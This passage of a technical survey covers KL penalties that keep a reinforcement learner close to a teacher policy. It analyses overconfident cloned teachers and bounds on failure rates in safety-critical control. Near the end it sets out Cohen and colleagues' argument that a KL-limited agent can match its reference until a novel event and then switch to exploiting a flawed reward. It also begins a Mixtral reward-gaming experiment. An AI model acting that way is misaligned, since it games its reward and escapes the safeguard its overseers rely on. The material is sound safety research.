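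Cho and colleagues also derive a bound on regret, which is the total return lost over training compared with always using the best policy. With T₁ steps under the penalty and T₂ steps after it,

regret ≤ T₁Δ + c Σ √δₜ + regret of the free learner over T₂ steps.

Δ is the gap between the best policy's return and the teacher's. The second term bounds the loss from straying from the teacher, where δₜ is the KL divergence allowed at step t and c depends on the problem. A long period of guidance loses little return if the teacher is nearly optimal, because Δ is small, but every extra step loses a lot if the teacher is poor. The bound treats the last term as given, so it doesn't show that early guidance improves the later phase.

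A schedule lowers the weight whether or not the learner has found a reward, a weakness that matters most when rewards are sparse. Suppose the teacher with the blind spot guides a learner on the 20-step task, and the weight reaches zero after 80,000 steps, or 4,000 episodes. Even if the learner copied the teacher perfectly until then, it would have a 58% chance of losing its guidance before its first success.

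*ANCHOR* also performed poorly when exploration was hard. In a larger ant maze, it ended with a lower success rate than the pretrained policy, although the penalty faded over all 400,000 steps. Keeping the penalty and the critic's pessimism at full strength improved average performance during training but did not significantly improve final performance. On a task where a robot hand had to move an object, the pretrained policy almost never succeeded, and neither *ANCHOR* nor any competing method made progress.

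The most extreme schedule drops the penalty as soon as online learning begins. *Adversarial Fine-tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control* (2025) does this so the policy can change more freely. The early collapses in *ANCHOR* suggest that dropping the penalty this early is risky on a real machine unless something else protects the policy during the transition.

### Aiming for a set divergence

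A third rule, which ARAC and the policy constraint in the driving study both use, fixes how far the learner may depart from the teacher and lets α adjust:

α ← max(0, α + η(KL(π‖π₀) − ε)),

where ε is the allowed divergence and η is a small step size.

A divergence target ε is easier to carry over to a new task than a temperature, because it doesn't depend on the scale of the rewards. But if ε stays fixed, it can permanently exclude the best policy, however strongly the critic's estimates support it.

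The effect of the limit also depends on whether it applies to the average divergence over states or to the divergence in each state. In the 20-step task with the blind spot, the optimal policy diverges from the teacher by 0.45 per step on average, but by 6.9 at the blind spot. A limit of 0.8 on the average allows the optimal policy. A limit of 0.8 in every state would cap the probability of the right action at the blind spot at about 18.5%, so the learner could never succeed more often than that.

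One way to loosen a per-state limit is to widen it where the teacher is unsure. Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, did this on real robots, with a person who could take over during training. Their method, SiLRI, fits a normal distribution to the person's actions in each state. It then measures the squared distance d(s) between the learner's action and the mean of that distribution, and allows

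d(s) ≤ 6σ(s) + 0.1,

where σ(s) is the average standard deviation of the person's actions and 6 is the number of action dimensions. A network outputs a separate multiplier λ(s) for each state, which rises when d(s) is over the limit and falls when it is under. The actor minimises

(−Q(s, π(s)) + λ(s)d(s)) / (1 + λ(s)).

The penalty is a squared distance rather than a KL divergence, but the multiplier works the same way. The learner has to stay close to the person's actions where they are consistent, while the critic has more influence where the person fumbles, such as when threading a decorative knot onto a hook.

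Zhao and colleagues tested SiLRI on eight tasks, with 20 initial demonstrations for each. It opened a cabinet with about 90% success after 15 minutes of training, while two other reinforcement learners took 10 to 20 minutes longer. On the knot task, it reached a steady 100% after an hour. A method that only imitated a person fell to 40% as it trained on more of that person's imperfect corrections.

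Zhao and colleagues replaced their state-dependent multiplier with a constant 0.5 on a task of closing a trash bin. The robot learned just as quickly at first, but its success rate later dropped as it received more imperfect corrections. This matches the weakness of constant weights in *ANCHOR*. But they tried only one constant and did not test an adaptive multiplier shared by all states, so the benefit may come from adapting the weight over time rather than varying it by state.

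The multiplier can also become unstable, because nothing stops it from growing very large while the learner is over the limit. SiLRI guards against this by dividing the actor's loss by 1 + λ(s) and by training the multiplier network at a hundredth of the other networks' learning rate. At that rate, the multiplier can't respond quickly if the policy suddenly departs from the teacher. The limit is also tightest where the person is most consistent, so the learner has the least room to depart from mistakes the person makes consistently.

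### Adapting to the teacher's quality

The rules so far respond to time or to distance from the teacher. A more direct approach asks whether the teacher is helping. Shenfeld and colleagues do this in *TGRL* by training two policies at once. The main policy π learns from both the reward and the teacher, while an auxiliary policy π_R learns from the reward alone. The weight on the teacher is

α/(1 + λ), where λ ← max(0, λ − μ(J_r(π) − J_r(π_R)))

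and μ is a step size. If the guided policy earns more than the unguided one, λ falls and the teacher's weight rises toward its maximum, α. If the unguided policy does better, the weight falls.

The teacher term in *TGRL* is the cross-entropy −Σ π(a) ln π₀(a), which equals KL(π‖π₀) plus the learner's entropy, so it discourages randomness in the learner as well as disagreement with the teacher. *TGRL* caps the term because it would otherwise be infinite for actions the teacher never takes. In one experiment, a simulated robot hand had to turn a pen using only its sense of touch. Methods that only copied the teacher performed far worse than the teacher, and plain reinforcement learning took a long time. *TGRL* solved the task with much less experience.

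This comparison is risky in a safety-critical system because the auxiliary policy collects half of the training episodes. On an insulin pump, a learner with no teacher penalty would control the pump on half the days, when the teacher is most needed. The rule also cannot adjust λ until one of the policies earns a reward, which would probably take thousands of episodes with the blind-spot teacher.

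Both *TGRL* and the original kickstarting method give a teacher the same weight in every state, but a teacher can be excellent in most states and terrible in a few. Centa and Preux (2023), in *Soft Action Priors*, therefore learn a weight ω(s) between 0 and 1 for each state. Their main method adds ω(s′) ln π₀(a′|s′) to the reward, where s′ and a′ are the next state and action, and a matching cross-entropy term to the actor's loss. It trains the weights by minimising

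(V(s) − r − γV(s′) − ω(s′) ln π₀(a′|s′))².

This is the critic's squared error, with the teacher's bonus counted as part of the reward. It is meant to give the teacher more weight where its bonus helps to explain the critic's errors on the original task. But it is only an indirect measure of the teacher's quality. If the critic fitted its targets exactly, the error would be zero for both good and bad teachers, and the weights would stop changing.

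Centa and Preux tested the weights in 1,000 small grid worlds, where the teachers were trained policies they had deliberately damaged. In some tests, the teacher gave bad advice at random moments. In others, it always gave bad advice in three, five or ten particular states. Three bad states were enough to make ordinary distillation, which copies the teacher with equal weight everywhere, worse than having no teacher. The adaptive methods still learned faster than an unguided learner. Three states could matter this much because Centa and Preux chose ones that the learner was likely to visit, and a trained policy's route was only about ten steps long.

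The learned weights distinguished good advice from bad, but not sharply. With three damaged states, where the teacher's advice was always bad, the average weight was 0.30 in those states and 0.43 elsewhere. The teacher therefore had about 70% of its usual influence in the damaged states. One reason is that the weights start at about 0.5 and barely change in states the learner seldom visits. Tian and colleagues also vary the teacher's influence by state, but apply it to the executed action instead of the loss.

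Centa and Preux then tested the methods on five simulated walking and running robots, using PPO and 20 training runs per method. With ordinary distillation, the learner often picked up the teacher's behaviour quickly and then got worse, and on two robots it made no progress. The adaptive version was more reliable and beat unguided PPO on four of the five. Large updates to the weights worked best on the two robots where ordinary distillation did poorly, and small updates generally worked well where it did well. The adaptive weights therefore made a bad teacher less harmful, but someone still had to tune how quickly the learner stopped following it.

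## What goes wrong when the teacher is confident about states it has never seen?

A cloned policy assigns probabilities to actions in every state, including states no expert visited. If it concentrates them on one action in an unvisited state, the KL penalty holds the learner to that guess as firmly as to a demonstrated action. Clones that are ordinary neural networks are commonly this confident, and the resulting penalty can prevent learning altogether.

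### How a clone becomes overconfident

Suppose a network reads a patient's state s and outputs a normal distribution over doses, with mean μ₀(s) and standard deviation σ₀(s). Behavioural cloning usually fits both by maximum likelihood, which means finding the weights that make the recorded doses as probable as possible. For one recorded dose a, the loss is, apart from a constant,

ln σ₀(s) + (a − μ₀(s))²/(2σ₀(s)²).

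For a given error a − μ₀(s), the loss is smallest when σ₀(s) equals the size of that error. If the mean misses the recorded doses by about half a unit, the best standard deviation is about half a unit, and it falls to 0.05 once the network fits the records to within 0.05 units.

The loss is summed only over recorded states, so it does not train the network to predict a wide distribution anywhere else. At a glucose level missing from the records, σ₀ is whatever the weights produce. The learned width reflects how much the expert's doses varied and does not account for a lack of data.

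Rudner and colleagues measured the result on a task in which a simulated robot hand opens a door. The cloned network's variance was small along the demonstrations and nearly zero away from them, where it kept falling as cloning continued. They found the same collapse on other tasks. *XQCfD* makes a weaker claim, that a standard network's output in unfamiliar states is undefined, so the distribution could be too wide in some of those states.

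### What a narrow teacher does to the learner

For two normal distributions, the penalty is

KL(π‖π₀) = ln(σ₀/σ) + (σ² + (μ − μ₀)²)/(2σ₀²) − 1/2,

where μ and σ belong to the learner. If both have the same width, only (μ − μ₀)²/(2σ₀²) remains. A teacher with a tenth of the standard deviation therefore makes the same disagreement a hundred times as expensive.

In a state where the critic's estimate is Q(a) = −(a − 1)²/2, the best action is 1. The teacher's policy there has mean 0 and standard deviation σ₀, and α = 0.1. If the learner has the same standard deviation, moving its mean from 0 to 1 gains 0.5 in value, and the table shows the resulting penalty. The best compromise between value and penalty is the reweighted policy from before, the teacher's bell curve times exp(Q/α). In this case, it is another bell curve, with mean σ₀²/(σ₀² + α).

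| Teacher's variance σ₀² | Penalty for moving the mean to 1 | Teacher's pull on the action a = 1 | Learner's best mean action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.71 |
| 0.01 | 5 | 10 | 0.09 |
| 0.001 | 50 | 100 | 0.01 |

The third column shows the effect on training. SAC's actor learns from the slope of its loss with respect to each sampled action, and the teacher adds the term

α(a − μ₀)/σ₀²

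to that slope. The term grows as one over the teacher's variance, and Rudner and colleagues proved that the actor's gradient grows without limit as the variance approaches zero. The critic's own slope is never more than 1 between the actions 0 and 1, so at a variance of 0.001 its signal is lost. Even a learner whose mean matches the teacher's gets erratic updates. If its standard deviation is 0.1, a typical sampled action gives a pull of about 10 in one direction or the other.

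The penalty also harms the critics' training if their targets include it. In the last row, visiting this state and choosing the best action lowers the target by about 50, in a task where success may be worth 1. Rudner and colleagues saw the critics' gradients explode along with the actor's.

Lowering α would weaken the teacher's influence in unfamiliar states, but also in familiar ones, where the demonstrations are most reliable. To bring the learner's mean up to 0.9 when the teacher's variance is 0.001, α would have to be about 0.0001. In a familiar state where the teacher's variance is 0.01, the same α would put the learner's mean at 0.99, so the demonstrations would have almost no influence there. *XQCfD* warns of the same trade-off.

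### Separating the teacher's variance from its mean

An overconfident clone may also have a poor mean, so bad results alone would not show which problem caused them. Rudner and colleagues therefore ran two experiments that held the mean fixed.

The first used simulated walking and running robots. The teacher's mean action reached 60% of optimal performance, and its variance was 0.01, 0.005 or 0.001 in every state. As the variance shrank, the KL penalty and the gradients exploded, and the learner's returns collapsed or stopped improving. The researchers also tried smaller variances, but the gradients became too large for the computer's arithmetic.

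This experiment is weaker evidence of harm than it appears, because a lower temperature α might have undone part of the harm. The learner's mean depends on α and the variance σ₀² only through their ratio, so cutting the variance tenfold at a fixed temperature has much the same effect as raising the temperature tenfold.

The second experiment, on the door task, leaves fewer alternative explanations because the teachers differed only in how their variance changed from state to state. They all had the same mean, and following it alone opened the door about 80% of the time. The variance came from either a Gaussian process, a statistical model explained below, or one of several neural-network methods. The network methods included an ensemble of networks, as in the earlier driving study, and Monte Carlo dropout, which measures how much one network's output changes when random parts of it are switched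 off.

The learner reached nearly 100% success with the Gaussian process variance, but with the network variances it reached at most 20% and then got worse. In the network cases, the teacher's recommended actions were good but it was overconfident in states it had never seen, so the learner ended up performing far worse than the teacher.

The network variances in these experiments had a floor of about 0.01, so a floor does not solve the problem. The table above suggests that this is because a variance of 0.01 keeps the gradients finite but still holds the learner's mean at 0.09. A higher floor everywhere would weaken the teacher's guidance in the states it was trained on. Rudner and colleagues used one fixed temperature for each group of tasks, so the network-based teachers might have done better with a temperature tuned for them. But no single temperature can correct a teacher whose variance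 is smallest in the states least like its training data.

Several other repairs also fell short:

- An entropy bonus during cloning left the variance high near the demonstrations and low elsewhere, with scattered islands of high variance.
- A penalty on large network weights did not fix the pattern either, and when it was too strong the network fitted the demonstrations badly.
- An ensemble's variance still collapsed in some regions away from the demonstrations, though not in all of them.
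- A Laplace distribution has heavier tails than a normal one, so its pull grows as 1/σ₀ instead of 1/σ₀². It gave a slight gain over SAC on a four-legged robot but learned nothing useful on the door task or a pen-turning task, even with automatic tuning of α.

Ensembles seem to be a partial remedy that works when demonstrations cover most of the states the learner will meet. That would reconcile the door result with the driving study by Huang and colleagues, which found that five cloned networks made a better teacher than one. Rudner and colleagues also found that ensembles did nearly as well as the Gaussian process on a simulated running robot with 15 demonstrations.

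### A teacher that knows how far it is from its data

A Gaussian process predicts an action by comparing the current state with every recorded state. A kernel k(s, s′) scores how similar two states are. One common choice is exp(−d²/2ℓ²), where d is the distance between the states and ℓ is a length scale. If S stands for the recorded states and A for the recorded actions, the prediction has

mean μ₀(s) = k(s, S) k(S, S)⁻¹ A and

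variance σ₀²(s) = k(s, s) − k(s, S) k(S, S)⁻¹ k(S, s).

With a single demonstration of action a₁, the mean reduces to k × a₁ and the variance to 1 − k². At the demonstrated state, k is 1 and the variance is zero, apart from a little noise that implementations usually add. One length scale away, k is 0.61 and the variance is 0.63. Three length scales away, k is 0.01 and the variance is almost 1, its value before any data is seen.

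If the demonstrated action was 0, and the critic and α are as before, the learner's best mean action is 0.86 one length scale from the demonstrated state and 0.91 far from it. The teacher's influence weakens with distance, and fitting the demonstrations more closely doesn't strengthen it, provided the length scale is sensible.

With this teacher, the learner reached a stable 90% success rate at opening the door after 100,000 steps, starting from 25 demonstrations and a reward only for success. AWAC, which copies the better actions in its buffer, needed about four times as many steps. On the running robot, one 1,000-step demonstration worked as well as 15, and this teacher's advantage over the network-based teachers was larger with just one.

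The price is computing time, because the cost of each evaluation grows with the square of the number of recorded steps. Rudner and colleagues timed one epoch of training with each kind of teacher on a single graphics card:

| Task | Recorded steps | Neural network (seconds) | Gaussian process (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running robot | 1,000 | 12.0 | 16.1 |
| Running robot | 5,000 | 11.6 | 18.3 |
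| Running robot | 15,000 | 12.0 | 46.5 |
| Door opening | 1,000 | 19.6 | 23.8 |
| Door opening | 5,000 | 19.6 | 33.6 |

Rudner and colleagues call the increase in computing time modest, though with 15,000 steps it is nearly fourfold. A few extra seconds on a graphics card matter little on a real machine, where each failed trial can cause damage. Camera images are a bigger obstacle, because the pixel-by-pixel distance between two images is a poor measure of whether they show similar situations. The researchers name learning from images as a case that needs better models.

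### A network that returns to its starting point

*XQCfD* builds the same behaviour into a neural network using HetStat, a design Watson and colleagues introduced in earlier work on imitation. The name is short for heteroscedastic, meaning the variance can differ between states, and stationary, meaning the similarity of two states depends only on the distance between them.

The last layer does the work. It turns the state into a long list of features φ(s) and multiplies them by weights w that follow a normal distribution with mean m and covariance Σ. The result z is also normal, with

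mean m·φ(s) and variance φ(s)ᵀ Σ φ(s).

The action is tanh(z), which lies between −1 and 1. If z has mean 0 and a standard deviation of about 0.9, the actions are spread almost evenly over that range.

The features are random Fourier features. One way to build them is to draw n random vectors v once, keep them fixed, and let φ(s) contain cos(v·s) and sin(v·s) for each v, all divided by √n. Because cos² + sin² = 1, φ(s) has length 1 in every state, so an untrained network has the same variance everywhere. The product φ(s)·φ(s′) averages about exp(−d²/2), where d is the distance between s and s′. This is again the Gaussian process kernel with ℓ = 1. For two states three units apart, it is about 0.01. Cloning therefore changes the weights that matter near the demonstrations but barely alters predictions far away, which stay close to uniform.

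In practice, *XQCfD* first passes the state through ordinary network layers and applies the random features to their output. It therefore measures distance between states in that learned representation. If those layers map a dangerous new state close to a familiar one, the teacher will still be confident in the new state.

Unlike plain maximum likelihood, the cloning loss trains the mean with squared error and uses the likelihood to train only the part of the network that sets the variance, so a large variance can't compensate for a badly fitted mean. The learner has the same architecture as the clone, so it can start as an exact copy. Rudner and colleagues instead used an ordinary network as the learner, and on the hand tasks they first had to train it to match the Gaussian process.

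*XQCfD* tested the design by replacing the stationary network with a standard one on its 11 robot tasks. The stationary network gave clearly steadier learning on six. On the task of picking up and placing a can, it reduced the condition number of the actor's loss about a hundredfold. The condition number is the ratio of the loss's steepest curvature to its shallowest. When it is large, a step small enough to be safe in the steep direction makes almost no progress in the shallow one.

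Only one task, making coffee, needed both the stationary network and the KL penalty. This doesn't fit the theory well, because a teacher's overconfidence does harm through the penalty, so we would expect the two parts to matter on the same tasks. The stationary network may help partly by making the actor easier to train, and the experiment can't separate this from any effect on exploration.

Other evidence suggests that a stationary network is not enough by itself. Scherer, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards*, trained a small HetStat policy alongside a large pretrained robot model, and the robot executed the average of their two actions. They compared this method with a reinforcement learner that used the same HetStat policy, cloning and demonstrations, but had a sparse reward and no KL penalty toward the clone.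 When the task was to put away a hammer, the large model alone succeeded about 98% of the time. Averaged over training, the full method succeeded about 99% of the time and the comparison learner about 29%.

In the full method, the stationary clone also supplies the reward, which is a constant times

ln π₀(a|s) − ln u(a),

where u is the uniform distribution. On the range from −1 to 1, u is 0.5. If the clone's density at a demonstrated action is 4, the logarithms give +2.1. An action in the same state with a density of 0.05 gets −2.3. In an unfamiliar state the clone is close to uniform, so every action gets about 0, and the learner does better by going back to states it knows. An ordinary clone would ruin this reward by paying for arbitrary actions in states that no expert had visited.

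The method matched or improved on the large model in all six simulated tasks without an initial drop in performance, and raised the success rate on threading from 14% to 92%. It made little progress on a long nut-assembly task. The comparison learner lacked both the reward and the penalty, so the study doesn't show how much each contributed.

### Widening the clone where data are thin

Overconfidence also appears in states that the expert visited only a few times. Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior Behavioral Cloning*, start from a simple count. Suppose a state allows four actions and the records show three visits, all with action A. Ordinary cloning gives A a probability of 1 and the other three actions zero, and no KL-regularised learner can then ever take them. If every way the expert might behave was equally likely beforehand, the average over what remains plausible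 is

(times the expert took the action + 1)/(visits + number of actions).

This gives A a probability of 4/7, or 57%, and each of the others 14%. After 300 visits, all with A, the others would get only 0.3% each.

On its own, this estimate would make the robot clumsy, so Wagenmaker and colleagues mix a little of it into the ordinary clone. For a 20-step task the mixing weight is about 1/20, so after three visits to a state, each unseen action gets a probability of about 0.7%. They prove that the mixture has the same performance guarantee as ordinary cloning, up to constant factors, and that it gives reasonable probability to everything the expert might do. Adding the same amount of random noise in every state can't achieve both nearly as well, because it also disturbs the robot's actions in states where the expert's behaviour is well known.

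For robots, they train an ensemble on random resamples of the demonstrations and measure its disagreement in each state. They then add noise of that size to the recorded actions before cloning them. This relies on the kind of ensemble that failed on the door task, but the problem is easier here because the ensemble is only used on states in the demonstrations.

Before any reinforcement learning, the widened clone succeeded 23.5% of the time across 16 simulated kitchen tasks, and the ordinary one 22.2%. Each clone then made 2,000 practice attempts, and a critic learned from them to pick the best of several actions the clone proposed. Success rose to 63.4% with the widened clone and 36.3% with the ordinary one. For a test on a real robot arm, the clones were trained on ten demonstrations of putting toy corn in a pot. After 100 practice attempts, the widened clone's successes rose from 7 to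 13 out of 20, and the ordinary clone's from 3 to 5.

Most of the benefit came from giving the critic a wider set of actions to choose from, not from more varied practice. On a simulated lifting task, a critic trained on the ordinary clone's attempts reached 82.7% when it chose among the widened clone's actions and 68.1% when it chose among the ordinary clone's. Practising with the widened clone and then choosing among the ordinary clone's actions gave only 29.4%. None of these tests used a KL penalty.

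### Diffusion and flow models as teachers

Many recent robot policies are diffusion models, which turn random noise into an action over a series of denoising steps. Flow models also start from noise, but follow a learned velocity to reach an action. Unlike a single bell curve, both can represent an expert who switches between two different actions. But *XQCfD* notes that such policies are not yet stationary, and they too can be confident about states they have never seen.

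He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Diffusion Policies*, trained a diffusion policy on 30 demonstrations of grasping a cup, then showed it cups in new places, scenes with distracting objects, and pictures of a cat and a dog. In every case the policy produced almost exactly one of the recorded action sequences, and with unfamiliar images it tended to repeat the same one or two. The researchers expect that much larger datasets may change this. For small datasets, they propose an explicit lookup table that finds the most similar training image and gives a warning when even that image is too different.

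A KL penalty toward a diffusion teacher also has a practical difficulty, since the probability of a finished action is hard to compute. Gao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Behavior-Regularized Diffusion Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add up the divergence over the denoising steps instead. Each step of both models is a normal distribution with the same fixed variance σₙ², so the divergence at step n is

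‖μₙ(learner) − μₙ(teacher)‖²/(2σₙ²).

A preset noise schedule fixes these variances, so cloning can't shrink them, but the teacher can still be overconfident. Gao and colleagues prove that the summed penalty has the same optimal policy as the ordinary KL penalty. If the teacher's denoising steps always lead to one recorded action, that policy still gives other actions almost no probability.

*Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) trains a policy offline under safety constraints. It keeps the learner's policy a simple normal distribution and gets the penalty's gradient from the diffusion model's score, which is the slope of the log-probability with respect to the action. For a normal distribution, the score is −(a − μ₀)/σ₀², the same term that explodes in the example above, so a very concentrated diffusion teacher can cause the same problem.

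One way to avoid dividing by the teacher's variance is to drop the KL penalty. In *Flow Q-Learning* by Park, Li and Levine (2025), the teacher is a flow model that clones the data by turning random noise into actions, and a separate learner turns the same noise into an action in one step. The penalty is α times the squared distance between the two actions. In the earlier example with α = 0.1, the learner's mean action would be 1/(1 + 2α), or 0.83, whether the teacher's variance was 0.25 or 0.001. A narrow teacher therefore can't make the gradient explode. But the pull also doesn't weaken where the teacher is rightly unsure, so the method loses the advantage of a well-calibrated teacher.

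*MIFLOW* (2026) instead continually relearns the reference from the learner's own recent behaviour. The reference then has data from the states the learner now visits, but it gradually stops imitating the expert.

### Freedom to explore where nobody knows what is safe

Gaussian processes and stationary networks help the learner by making the teacher uncertain in unfamiliar states. But in a safety-critical system, no expert has shown which actions are safe in those states.

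Suppose the insulin records contain no glucose readings below 70 and a patient's glucose drops to 50. A stationary teacher spreads its probability over nearly the whole range of doses. Until the critic has learned something about such states, the KL-regularised learner copies its teacher, so it picks doses almost at random for a patient whose glucose is already dangerously low. An overconfident clone would instead repeat one arbitrary dose, which might be harmless or fatal, and the penalty would discourage the learner from trying anything else.

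A vague teacher also weakens the penalty for departing from it. Moving the mean action from 0 to 1 incurs a penalty of 5 when the teacher's variance is 0.01 but only 0.05 when it is 1, so a learner that gains from departing may steer toward states outside the teacher's data. Rudner and colleagues and *XQCfD* measured returns and success rates, not failures during training, so their results support using vague teachers to learn faster but don't show how they affect safety.

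Far from the data, a Gaussian process teacher's prediction returns to a prior mean and variance that the designer chooses. The designer could use the output of a conservative controller as the prior mean and make the prior variance small enough to keep the learner near it. The teacher would then fall back on a cautious rule in unfamiliar states, though the learner would explore them more slowly. This design would be safe only if the controller also worked in states that the expert's records don't cover.

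## Does staying close to a teacher guarantee safe behaviour?

Limiting the learner's KL divergence from the teacher limits how often the learner can fail, but only loosely when the teacher rarely fails. This limit is also relative to the policy used in the penalty, which is often a clone of the expert rather than the expert itself.

### From divergence to failure rate

Suppose the teacher fails in a fraction p of episodes and the learner in a fraction q. Let D be the KL divergence of the learner's distribution over whole episodes from the teacher's. Now sort the episodes into two groups, failures and everything else. Merging outcomes into groups can never increase a KL divergence, a fact known as the data-processing inequality, so

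q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ D.

The largest q that satisfies this is the highest failure rate the limit allows. If a teacher fails in 1 of 10,000 episodes and D is 0.5 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms), the two terms at q = 0.086 are 0.58 and −0.08, which add up to 0.5. The learner could therefore fail in up to 8.6% of episodes, 860 times as often as its teacher.

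| Total divergence per episode (nats) | Highest failure rate if the teacher fails 1 time in 10,000 | Highest failure rate if the teacher fails 1 time in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.38% | 0.16% |
| 0.1 | 2.3% | 1.2% |
| 0.5 | 8.6% | 5.1% |
| 1 | 15.5% | 9.5% |

Making the teacher a hundred times safer lowers the learner's allowed failure rate by only about 40% to 60%, because that rate depends on the teacher's failure probability, p, mainly through its logarithm. To keep the learner below one failure in 1,000 episodes with the first teacher, which fails once in 10,000, the KL divergence D would have to be at most 0.0014 nats. A limit of 9.2 nats, which is ln 10,000, would allow the learner to fail in every episode.

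These figures are upper limits on the failure rate. Reinforcement learning lowers that rate when the reward and critic are accurate. The limits matter when either is wrong, which is also when a designer most needs the penalty to protect the system.

A penalty with a fixed weight α limits the KL divergence D from the teacher only indirectly. The teacher's own penalty is zero, so the best penalised policy must gain at least αD in return over the teacher. If returns lie between 0 and 1, ignoring discounting, D can be as large as 1/α. At α = 0.1 that is 10 nats, which doesn't rule out any failure rate for the student if the teacher fails once in 10,000 episodes.

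Pinsker's inequality, a common shortcut, gives an even looser bound. It limits the difference between q and p to at most √(D/2), which is 50 percentage points at 0.5 nats. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) applies it to the rate of unsafe answers from a language model, and notes that a bound computed with a guardrail in the prompt doesn't carry over to chat without one. Similarly, a bound for a controller doesn't carry over to conditions that were absent when the algorithm computed the penalty.

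### Per-step, average and worst-case limits

The D in the inequality is the sum of the divergences at each step of an episode, averaged over the learner's own episodes. For an insulin pump that sets 144 doses a day, 0.5 nats per day is only 0.0035 nats per dose. Limits in practice are often much looser. In the driving study by Huang and colleagues, the policy constraint allowed a divergence of 0.8 at each decision, with ten decisions per second, so the total could pass 9.2 nats in 1.2 seconds.

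Limits that use the learner's own previous policy as the reference are weaker still. *Noise Space Learning for VLA Adaptation* (2026), a paper on robot policies, gives the example of a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 whose mean moves by v at every update. Each new policy has a divergence of v²/2 from the previous one, but after K updates the divergence from the original policy is K²v²/2. With v = 0.1, that is 0.005 per update and 50 after a hundred updates. The paper adds that no divergence value guarantees anything about collisions or forces without further assumptions about the robot and its surroundings.

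An average over states can also hide a large departure in a few of them. Suppose the average divergence is limited to 0.01 nats per step and the patient's glucose is dangerously low in one step out of a hundred. A learner that copies its teacher everywhere else can diverge by 1 nat when glucose is low. If the teacher gives a harmful dose there one time in 10,000, the learner can give it up to 15.5% of the time. *OSIL* (2026), which learns safe policies from recordings, proves a bound on lost reward that depends on the largest divergence in any state. Its algorithm limits the average instead, because the largest divergence is too hard to work with.

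### Would another distance be safer?

Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any event. A limit of 0.05 lets the learner fail in up to 5% of episodes even if the teacher never fails. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proves that, under such a limit, the policy with the highest expected reward raises the probability only of actions that maximise the reward function. If the reward is flawed and maximising it is dangerous, all the added probability goes to dangerous actions, however trustworthy the teacher is.

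KL divergence does better because it depends on the ratio of the two probabilities. If the teacher never causes an accident, neither does any policy with a finite KL(π‖π₀). Cohen and colleagues give this as the main reason to prefer KL. Two recent methods use the same logic. *Safe-Support Q-Learning* (2026) learns from a behaviour policy that stays inside a safe set of states. It notes that ordinary closeness constraints do not imply safety, since the recorded data may include unsafe states. *DexDICE* (2026) combines demonstrations from a safe expert and a more skilled one, and forbids the learner to go anywhere the safe expert never goes. This restriction only helps if the safe demonstrations exclude some of what the learner might otherwise do.

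The argument holds only for a probability of exactly zero, and a bell curve gives every dose some probability. For events that are merely rare, other measures give tighter bounds. *Distributional Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification for Rare Events* (Birrell, Dupuis and colleagues, 2019) traces the weakness of KL to the way it averages the logarithm of the probability ratio, since that average can stay small even when the ratio is enormous for a few outcomes. Rényi divergence of order 2 instead takes the logarithm of the average ratio, so large ratios count for much more. The strictest option is to cap the largest ratio.

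The table applies the two-outcome argument to each measure, with a limit of 0.5. The last column shows the highest success rate that the same limit allows when the teacher succeeds 12% of the time.

| Measure | Highest failure rate, teacher fails 1 in 10,000 | Highest failure rate, teacher fails 1 in a million | Highest success rate with a 12% teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL(π₀‖π) | 39% | 39% | 60% |
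| Reverse KL(π‖π₀) | 8.6% | 5.1% | 53% |
| Rényi divergence of order 2 | 0.82% | 0.081% | 38% |
| Logarithm of the largest ratio | 0.016% | 0.00016% | 20% |

The same numerical limit is stricter for measures lower in the table, so the rows are not directly comparable. The two failure columns show that when the teacher becomes a hundred times safer, the allowed failure rate falls about a hundredfold with a cap on the ratio, tenfold with the Rényi divergence and by less than half with reverse KL. But the same formula applies to successes, so a limit strict enough to keep the teacher's rare failures rare also prevents its rare successes from becoming common.

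The forward KL, KL(expert‖learner), gives almost no protection even when the teacher never fails, but it is often the only direction available. *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning* (2025) points out that recorded demonstrations let us calculate it but not the reverse, KL(learner‖expert), because they contain samples of the expert's actions but not the expert's action probabilities.

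### Close to a clone is not close to the expert

The same problem can arise when the teacher is a clone of the expert. Cloning makes KL(expert‖clone) small, and the penalty makes KL(learner‖clone) small, but the learner can still be far from the expert because KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality. Suppose the expert never gives ten units of insulin at bedtime, and the clone does so one time in 1,000 but otherwise matches the expert. Then KL(expert‖clone) is about 0.001. If the learner copies the clone exactly, KL(learner‖clone) is zero, but KL(learner‖expert) is infinite.

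Better clones might seem to solve this. Cohen and colleagues prove that even an ideal one leaves a gap. Their imitator is Solomonoff induction, which considers every computable way the expert might behave and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. Apart from this idealised imitator, the argument rests on two conditions:

- Something happens that has never happened before and that a short program can describe.
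- The reward is flawed, so that earning nearly the maximum is dangerous.

For every program that predicts the expert's behaviour, there is a slightly longer one, by Δ bits, that makes the same predictions until the new event occurs and then predicts reward-maximising behaviour. Both programs fit the past equally well because the event has never occurred, so the imitator still gives at least 2^−Δ of its total weight to programs that switch. If a learner starts maximising reward when the event occurs, its total divergence from the imitator over the rest of its existence is at most Δ bits, or about 0.69Δ nats.

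This limit doesn't depend on how long the learner runs afterwards or how cautious the expert was. The learner can imitate the expert without adding to the KL penalty until a suitable event occurs. More training data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that haven't yet occurred, and Cohen and colleagues show that their number falls extremely slowly.

The main difficulty in applying the theorem is the size of Δ, which includes the length of a program that describes the reward, the event and a search for good policies. The paper doesn't estimate Δ. If the program were a thousand bits long, the theorem would show danger only for budgets of about 700 nats, far above those used in practice. The theorem is more useful for understanding what happens as budgets and running times grow.

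### A language model that learned to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral, a language model trained only to predict text. An agent played a teacher in a conversation, and Mixtral played the student. Another model scored the positivity of the student's replies from 0 to 1, and the agent received that score as its reward. Mixtral was also the agent's reference policy, and the agent's network kept its total divergence from that policy within a limit of 10 or 20 nats. Each episode lasted 256 tokens (words or parts of words).

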